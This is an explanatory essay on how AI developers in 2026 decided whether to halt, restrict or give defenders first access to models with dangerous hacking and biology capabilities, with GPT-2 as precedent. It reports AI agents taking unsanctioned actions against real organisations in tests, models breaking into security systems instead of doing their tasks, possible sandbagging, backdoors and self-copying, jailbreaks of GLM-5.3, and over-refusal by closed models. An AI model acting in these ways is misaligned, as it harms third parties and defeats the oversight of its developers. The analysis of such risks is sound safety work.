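# Whether an AI developer should halt, restrict or give defenders first use of a model it judges dangerous

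## The decision and its three options

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. When a company finds such an ability, it must decide what to do with the model. It can halt, which may mean ending training, no longer using the model or not releasing it. It can release the model under restrictions. Or it can first equip the people who would have to defend against the new ability, so that they are ready when others get it. This choice seldom came up in public before 2026. That year two leading US developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each faced it several times, and they did not always make the same choice.

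Anthropic faced this decision in April, when it had finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff had been using in an early version since 24 February. It was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence when it is built, and it was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it could do both without human guidance in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model generally. It would give access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for security work. Anthropic noted in the same document that its safety policy had not required this decision.

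### Software flaws and safety frameworks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is the correction that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the program's makers do not know about, so no patch for it exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Flaws like this went unnoticed because finding them took expertise that few people have. A model that supplies this expertise cheaply helps both maintainers and attackers, so the capability is called dual-use.

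Developers try to decide in advance how they will handle such abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the companies wrote for themselves, both rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger precautions are required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as the point at which a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards (such as trained refusals, filters and account checks) during development and before release.

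A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026 and released it broadly, with protections, two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened those protections.

Anthropic's policy offered even less guidance on Mythos Preview. Under it, the company assessed the model for chemical and biological weapons, for misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals, or use of methods, that its developer did not intend) and for its ability to speed up research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even after a general release. It covered hacking skill, the main reason for withholding the model, in a separate chapter. Anthropic had also loosened the policy in February 2026, when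 it rolled back a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The April decision therefore rested on the company's judgement rather than on any rule it had set itself.

### What each option means

A developer can halt training, internal use or release, and it matters which, because each kind of halt leaves the other activities running.

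In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text. It then practises tasks in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Anthropic suspended only the higher-risk practice environments for its unreleased models, for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put at six weeks.

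None of these steps stopped all of a company's training or implied that the company thought AI development should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the November delay and also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Internal use is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its own staff for a 24-hour review, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic wrote in a risk assessment that it then used the model heavily for coding and generating data, while the public had no access to it. OpenAI imposed a broader halt in July 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute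 code or use tools with internet access.

A developer can halt release to keep the model from outsiders. OpenAI did this on 28 September, when it stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting release guards against misuse by customers, but not against the model misbehaving on the developer's own network or a thief copying its files.

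A restriction limits who gets the model or what the model will do for them. In June 2026, Anthropic used both limits on one generation of models. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), prevent everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or to ask about sensitive biological capabilities. It released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic warned that the precautions on Fable 5 were imperfect, as *Behold Mythos!* reported.

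Staged release is a restriction that loosens over time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines it as release in steps over a set period, with time between steps to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. It works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, and nobody can retrieve them once they leak. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

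Defender-first release gives defenders access to a model, or to what it produces, before the public gets the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. A developer can also keep the model and share only its output. Anthropic also did some of this, running the model on widely used software and reporting flaws to the maintainers. For many unpatched flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

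Organisations that hold the model can search their own code, including code no outsider may see, and many can do so at once. But each additional holder is another place where someone could steal the model or use it to attack. Sharing only reports and patches avoids that risk but leaves all the searching to the developer.

A developer can combine all three options, as Anthropic did in April 2026. The company halted public release, restricted the model to chosen organisations and to security work, and gave defenders first use. Its own staff kept using the model, so anyone who asks whether a developer "paused" a model has to say which activity they mean.

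### GPT-2 and what followed

The precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version less than a tenth the size. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would and to give the field time for discussion.

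People in the field disagreed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for work so easy to replicate, but might be of some use as a precedent (quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*).

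In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Four partner research institutions studied the model in the meantime. OpenAI also gave defenders early help in May by publishing a large sample of text from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, so that they could train people and software to recognise the models' output.

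*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored public forums during the nine months and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. The company attributed this discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of its own announcement. It conceded that it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

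The partners' findings were mixed. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size seemed to add little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

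By then OpenAI was losing control over the capability anyway. In August it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich dropped his plan to publish a copy after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show how feasible replication was. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released the model.

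This is weak evidence on whether withholding works, because the absence of visible misuse is about as consistent with the delay having worked as with the model never having been very dangerous. The episode does show that other developers will sometimes follow an example of restraint voluntarily. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI both held back large models of their own that year.

Still, withholding models did not become standard practice. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on machines it controlled and offered access through an interface, and ChatGPT followed as a public product. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Hosting made this practice easier to defend, because a developer can tighten a filter or close an account after releasing a hosted model, but it cannot take back published weights.

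Anthropic broke with the habit in 2026 because it did not think its safeguards could reliably block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine new ones on a less dangerous model first. Some observers were reminded of 2019. Mint pointed out that Amodei was OpenAI's research director then, which makes the comparison reasonable. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accepted that the caution might be justified but saw elements of a publicity stunt in it. Mint added that Anthropic would eventually charge Glasswing participants five times what it charged for the model's predecessor.

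The commercial motive is real, but the two warnings rest on different evidence. In 2019, OpenAI was guessing at what effects fluent text might have. Anthropic could name specific flaws, which the makers of the software could check and in some cases had already patched. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the OpenBSD correction in the project's public code and found that the surrounding lines were indeed some 27 years old. He judged the restriction a reasonable trade-off. It was also shorter than the restriction on GPT-2, as Anthropic had a model of the same class on general sale nine weeks later.

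### Decisions of 2026

- February: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outrun its control, according to Axios.
- 24 February: Anthropic opens an early Mythos Preview to its own staff after a 24-hour review.
- 7 April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public and gives it to defenders.
- 2 June: Anthropic, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), extends that access to about 150 more organisations.
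- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group with fewer.
- 7 August: OpenAI, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and slows its development.
- 18 August: OpenAI discloses its two-week pause in reinforcement learning.
- 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra Critical.
- 1 September: Anthropic discloses that it paused some training environments and security tests, Axios reports.
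- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra broadly, with stronger protections.
- 28 September: OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of access with fewer blocks to qualifying security professionals.
- 30 November: Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, delays its next pretraining run and sets a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, Scripps News reports.

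## Establishing what kind of danger the model poses

A dangerous model can do harm through misuse, when someone uses it for bad ends, or through misalignment, when it causes harm that nobody intended. OpenAI planned for both when it prepared Astra for release in September 2026, aiming to stop attackers from using the model against well-protected systems and to stop the model from attacking anything on its own. A developer has to work out which danger it faces before it chooses a response, because some measures that reduce misuse do nothing about misalignment, and sharing the model with defenders can make misalignment more dangerous.

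### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and access to the model, so restrictions and safeguards can reduce it. Preparing defenders also helps, since an attacker gains little from finding a flaw that everyone has already patched.

A misaligned model can do damage before release, during training and internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes what Mythos Preview might do inside an organisation that relies on it, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding a backdoor in the company's code, tampering with the training data of later models or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic thought that withholding the model from the public had reduced the risks of outside use enough to leave them out of the analysis. The internal risks remained because the model worked as an autonomous agent and had the opportunity to take most of these actions.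 The company rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that one of them was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Vetting customers cannot prevent this kind of accident, which can happen before a model has any customers.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model that people trust with more work can do greater damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to consider what the model will do when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits,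 as well as what a criminal could ask of it.

Defenders often want to use a model with its filters off and against realistic targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran agents this way in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

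AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured some of the tasks, had not told the agents what was off limits online and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It also cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under unusual conditions. But AISI specializes in testing dangerous models, and a bank or hospital that receives one for defensive work is unlikely to contain it better. A developer worried about misalignment therefore has to consider whether each recipient can isolate and monitor the model, as well as whether the recipient's motives can be trusted.

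Misalignment is also harder to measure than skill. In an OpenAI test with decoys, a model facing very hard tasks could break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A clarification added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

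Some critics think good results could be a bad sign. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that Anthropic had only superficially trained away signs that the model was thinking strategically towards unwanted actions, and that those signs had been useful warnings. Over the summer, after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

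### Software can be patched

The kind of misuse matters too, chiefly because defenders can act much faster in some fields than in others. Once the maker of a program knows about a flaw, it can send a patch to every user. AI can speed up this work. After OpenAI's experts tested Astra on real software, they had the model write reports and patches for the flaws it had found. Even when attackers find a flaw first, a patch usually follows soon after the attack is detected. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites research that found a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, between the two. Users then have to install the patch, which can take much longer.

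Defenses against biological threats take longer to put in place than software patches. Vaccines and drugs need safety trials and factories, even if an AI model speeds up their design, and detection networks and stockpiles are of little use unless governments build them before an outbreak. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from finding a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine within 100 days in an emergency. The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and the general sale of a similar model were long enough to fix many software flaws, but shorter than even CEPI's target for a single vaccine.

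Defender-first release in biology therefore cannot mean finding the weaknesses and closing them before everyone else gets the model. It might instead mean limiting the model to approved organisations, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. At launch in April 2026, these organisations had to be in the United States, do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. In September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

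At first this was restricted access more than defender-first release, as the early customers included drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme for defenders that the company added later. OpenAI sponsors access for developers working on early detection, screening and preparedness, and gives the model to selected government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help it design medical countermeasures, and CEPI has access for its vaccine work.

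Screening DNA orders is probably the nearest thing to a patch in this programme. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse to make sequences they recognise as dangerous. One participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building screening that judges what a sequence does, so that it can catch new designs as well as known ones. Better screening could protect against many threats at once and could be ready sooner than a vaccine, but attackers may also try to evade it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave a version without refusals its highest score so far on a test of evading such screening. That score was only marginally above the previous model's, and SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the best answer would work in practice.

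Most biological defences take a long time to put in place, so a developer that restricts a biological capability has to be ready to keep the restrictions for years while defenders catch up, or to rely on safeguards that will hold after release.

Evidence of a model's danger is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Vesti.bg, drawing on a report in TIME, quotes James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience as saying that cyber danger is easy to measure because one can see whether a model breaks into existing systems. Biological research has many stages and takes longer. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology added that people are known to want to carry out cyberattacks and to do so, whereas there is no comparable data on biological risks.

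Developers cannot let a model make a weapon to find out whether it could, so they use proxies. OpenAI distinguishes a High level, at which a model helps a novice with a known pathogen, from a Critical level, at which it helps an expert with a new one. To test for the Critical level, OpenAI gave Astra tasks such as predicting how changes to a harmless human protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the provisional threshold of 0.60. OpenAI based the threshold on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that it was difficult to set. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model could infer part of the answer from a variable's name. Anthropic's lower threshold covers help with known weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed that threshold, and applied strong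 safeguards anyway.

### Measuring the hacking ability of Astra and Mythos Preview

In cybersecurity, a tester can give a model a real program to attack and see whether the attack works. OpenAI's framework rates a model's capability as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) systems unaided. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

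Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, was weak evidence for either. The flaws were old enough that the model could have learned about them in training, and in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 more recent flaws in the same software, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

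The strongest evidence came from tests on widely used products. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety but could not offer Astra ideas or direct its research. Astra worked out an attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

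Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert-led tests it described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had good grounds for treating Astra as Critical, but the decision required judgement.

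AISI had been tracking models' cyber abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

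Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed AISI's other simulation, which was of an industrial system.

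These results may still understate the danger, because AISI capped how much computing each attempt could use and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, so the April failure was not proof of a lasting limit.

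### How much proof a developer needs

In August OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It based this decision on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. The alternative is to wait until someone has shown that the model does harm, or at least that it can.

The choice depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous, which has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. A $10 million precaution that would prevent a $1 billion loss is therefore worth taking if p is above 1 per cent. Being unable to rule out danger is a good enough reason to take cheap and reversible steps, such as better isolation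 and monitoring, but a poor reason to take expensive ones unless the possible loss is enormous.

Too much caution does harm partly because it hinders defenders. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to explain known software flaws, demonstrate them and turn them into attacks. Security experts had rated how close each demonstration would bring someone to a usable attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely refused anything. An attacker can switch to one of these, while a defender whose employer permits only the closed models loses the help. Biologists have the same problem with chatbots that will not discuss how viruses mutate. Diggans called such refusals frustrating but thought they were the right decision.

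The other mistake is to keep old precautions for too long because nothing has gone wrong yet. AISI had allowed its agents open internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it conceded after the July incident that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. The incident did little damage. That may be common in cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent and mostly limited, so a developer can learn from early misuse and tighten its filters. In biology the evidence is very thin and the first demonstration of harm could be an epidemic, so the case for acting on suspicion is much stronger there.

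A practical objection to the "cannot rule out" standard is that it may soon apply to every new model. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. A developer in this position can rule out less and less, whether or not its models are actually more dangerous, and a warning that applies to every model doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Anthropic's revised policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This avoids constant warnings but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company should have acted.

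Three weeks after its warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The early precautions look sensible, and they would have been just as reasonable if the tests had come out the other way. OpenAI had still shown only that the model could cause harm, so a company that required actual harm before acting would have kept waiting.

### The charge that warnings are publicity

Some people doubt the developers' account of the danger. Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran most of the early tests and stood to gain if customers believed the model was far ahead of its rivals. Mint reported that the company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and said it surely wanted to keep growing at that pace. OpenAI had earlier warned about GPT-2, but much more powerful models followed without disaster.

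The best evidence for the charge may come from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public within weeks. Saebo and colleagues describe its hacking ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview or marginally better. It completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, one might expect GPT-5.5 to have caused visible havoc.

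There are two reasons to doubt this comparison. AISI noted that its tests did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI put safeguards on the public version. The models may also have been less alike than AISI's simulation suggested. Mosk reports that in tests by a US government body, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. But even if the models were equally capable, that would mean Anthropic's lead was short, not that the danger was invented.

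Google's decision to join Project Glasswing also counts against the charge, because Google competes directly with Anthropic and a rival has little reason to help it advertise. Mint took the decision as a sign that the threat was credible. But Google might have joined just to get early access to a useful tool, so this is only moderate evidence.

Mosk's study is better because he looked at what happened to the participants' software. He compared the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms. This suggests the model was finding flaws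 before attackers did.

Mosk acknowledges that his findings are limited because Anthropic chose the participants, Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and he could count only the flaws that firms disclosed, not those that remained. His results also concern defence, so while they make it hard to believe that the model's abilities were invented for marketing, they cannot show how much damage attackers would have done with it.

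Out-Law reported that some commentators also wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. That explanation is less plausible for the events at AISI, which is not selling a model and published an account of its own mistakes.

Developers have a commercial motive, which is a reason to discount what they say about their own models and give more weight to what others can check. AISI could run its own exercises on Mythos Preview. Outsiders were less able to check Anthropic's statement that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, because most of those vulnerabilities were still secret.

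## Estimating who else will have the capability, and when

The sooner other people get the same capability, the less a developer gains from any precaution. Withholding a model for a month delays attackers by only a week if they will have an equally good one next week, but by the whole month if nobody else is close. The developer therefore has to estimate when attackers and defenders will each have a substitute, meaning another model or method that gives them roughly the same capability.

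### How soon others caught up with Mythos Preview

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI, its closest rival, needed less time. It released GPT-5.5 within weeks after Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 by July. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI ran both of its models on machines it controlled, behind safeguards, so an attacker could not get their full abilities just by opening an account.

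Open-weight models matter more here, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures their lag behind closed models by comparing release dates. In June the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. On AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as a model from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

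AISI cautioned that these figures did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By July, no open model had done so. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 slightly better than Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common kind of flaw, but he told SC Media that no open model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and placed it significantly below the frontier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

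Z.ai closed much of that gap within weeks. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, then published them less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

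Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Anthropic had warned about had arrived. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance.

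Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in showing that Z.ai's model was dangerous. Outside testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but disagreed on how far it was behind the leading models. CAISI estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests. The difference matters because, counting back from August, a four-month gap would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while a gap of six or seven months would put it level with those available before Mythos Preview.

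The answer also depends on the task. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 was therefore a poor substitute for Astra at carrying out a long attack, even though it was a close substitute for Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

The gap looked smaller still in November. The testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese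 AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports an even better result for open models, which matched or beat five closed ones at finding flaws planted in web applications. But none of the five came from Anthropic, and finding planted flaws in small test applications is much easier than finding flaws in a hardened browser.

A gap between release dates is only a rough guide to when attackers will have a capability. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, about six months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach of most small groups. Open models may be very cheap for those who can run them or rent access. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost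 about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

All these estimates concern hacking. AISI warned against applying its findings to other capabilities, so a developer withholding help with biological weapons cannot assume it has four to seven months, or that it has longer.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Rivals did catch up quickly, which seems to support the familiar argument that releasing a dangerous model now leaves the world no worse off if others will soon build the same thing.

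The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, arguing that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover found such excuses morally shabby but hard to refute. If the outcome is the same either way, someone who judges acts only by their consequences seems to have no objection.

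Some people would answer that a person should refuse to take part in wrongdoing even when refusing changes nothing. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. This may be a good reason for an engineer to resign. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it is meant to protect other people, and the principle applies even when nobody is protected.

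Releasing a dangerous model does harm if it lets attackers act sooner, even if others would eventually build an equivalent. Suppose that attackers with the model would do $50 million of damage a month, and that they will get a substitute in five months whatever the developer does. Releasing the model today then causes $250 million of damage that waiting would have prevented. If defenders use the five months to fix their software, waiting also reduces the damage in every month after that. The argument that others will build it anyway fully succeeds only if the lag before attackers get a substitute is zero. Otherwise, it is a reason to estimate the lag and the value of waiting.

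The argument also assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect when others get the capability. Commey lists several ways to get a substitute, including stealing a model's weights and distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs. Wider access can make distillation easier, so a developer that releases a model because rivals are close may help them catch up sooner. Other developers may also copy restraint, as happened briefly after GPT-2. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, as Baptista and Chen reported in August, but it still gave security partners two weeks' access to the model before publishing the weights.

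Some critics argue instead that the capability turned out to be less harmful than people feared. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had come out in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and that more than a month later there was little public evidence that much had changed.

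This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's partners had spent the months between April and August finding and fixing flaws, so the world was better prepared for GLM-5.3 than it would have been for Mythos Preview. Lambert also made his judgment before October, which brought a run of critical vulnerability disclosures and a rise in reported hacks that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A surge in disclosures is hard to interpret, since it may mean that defenders are finding flaws first.

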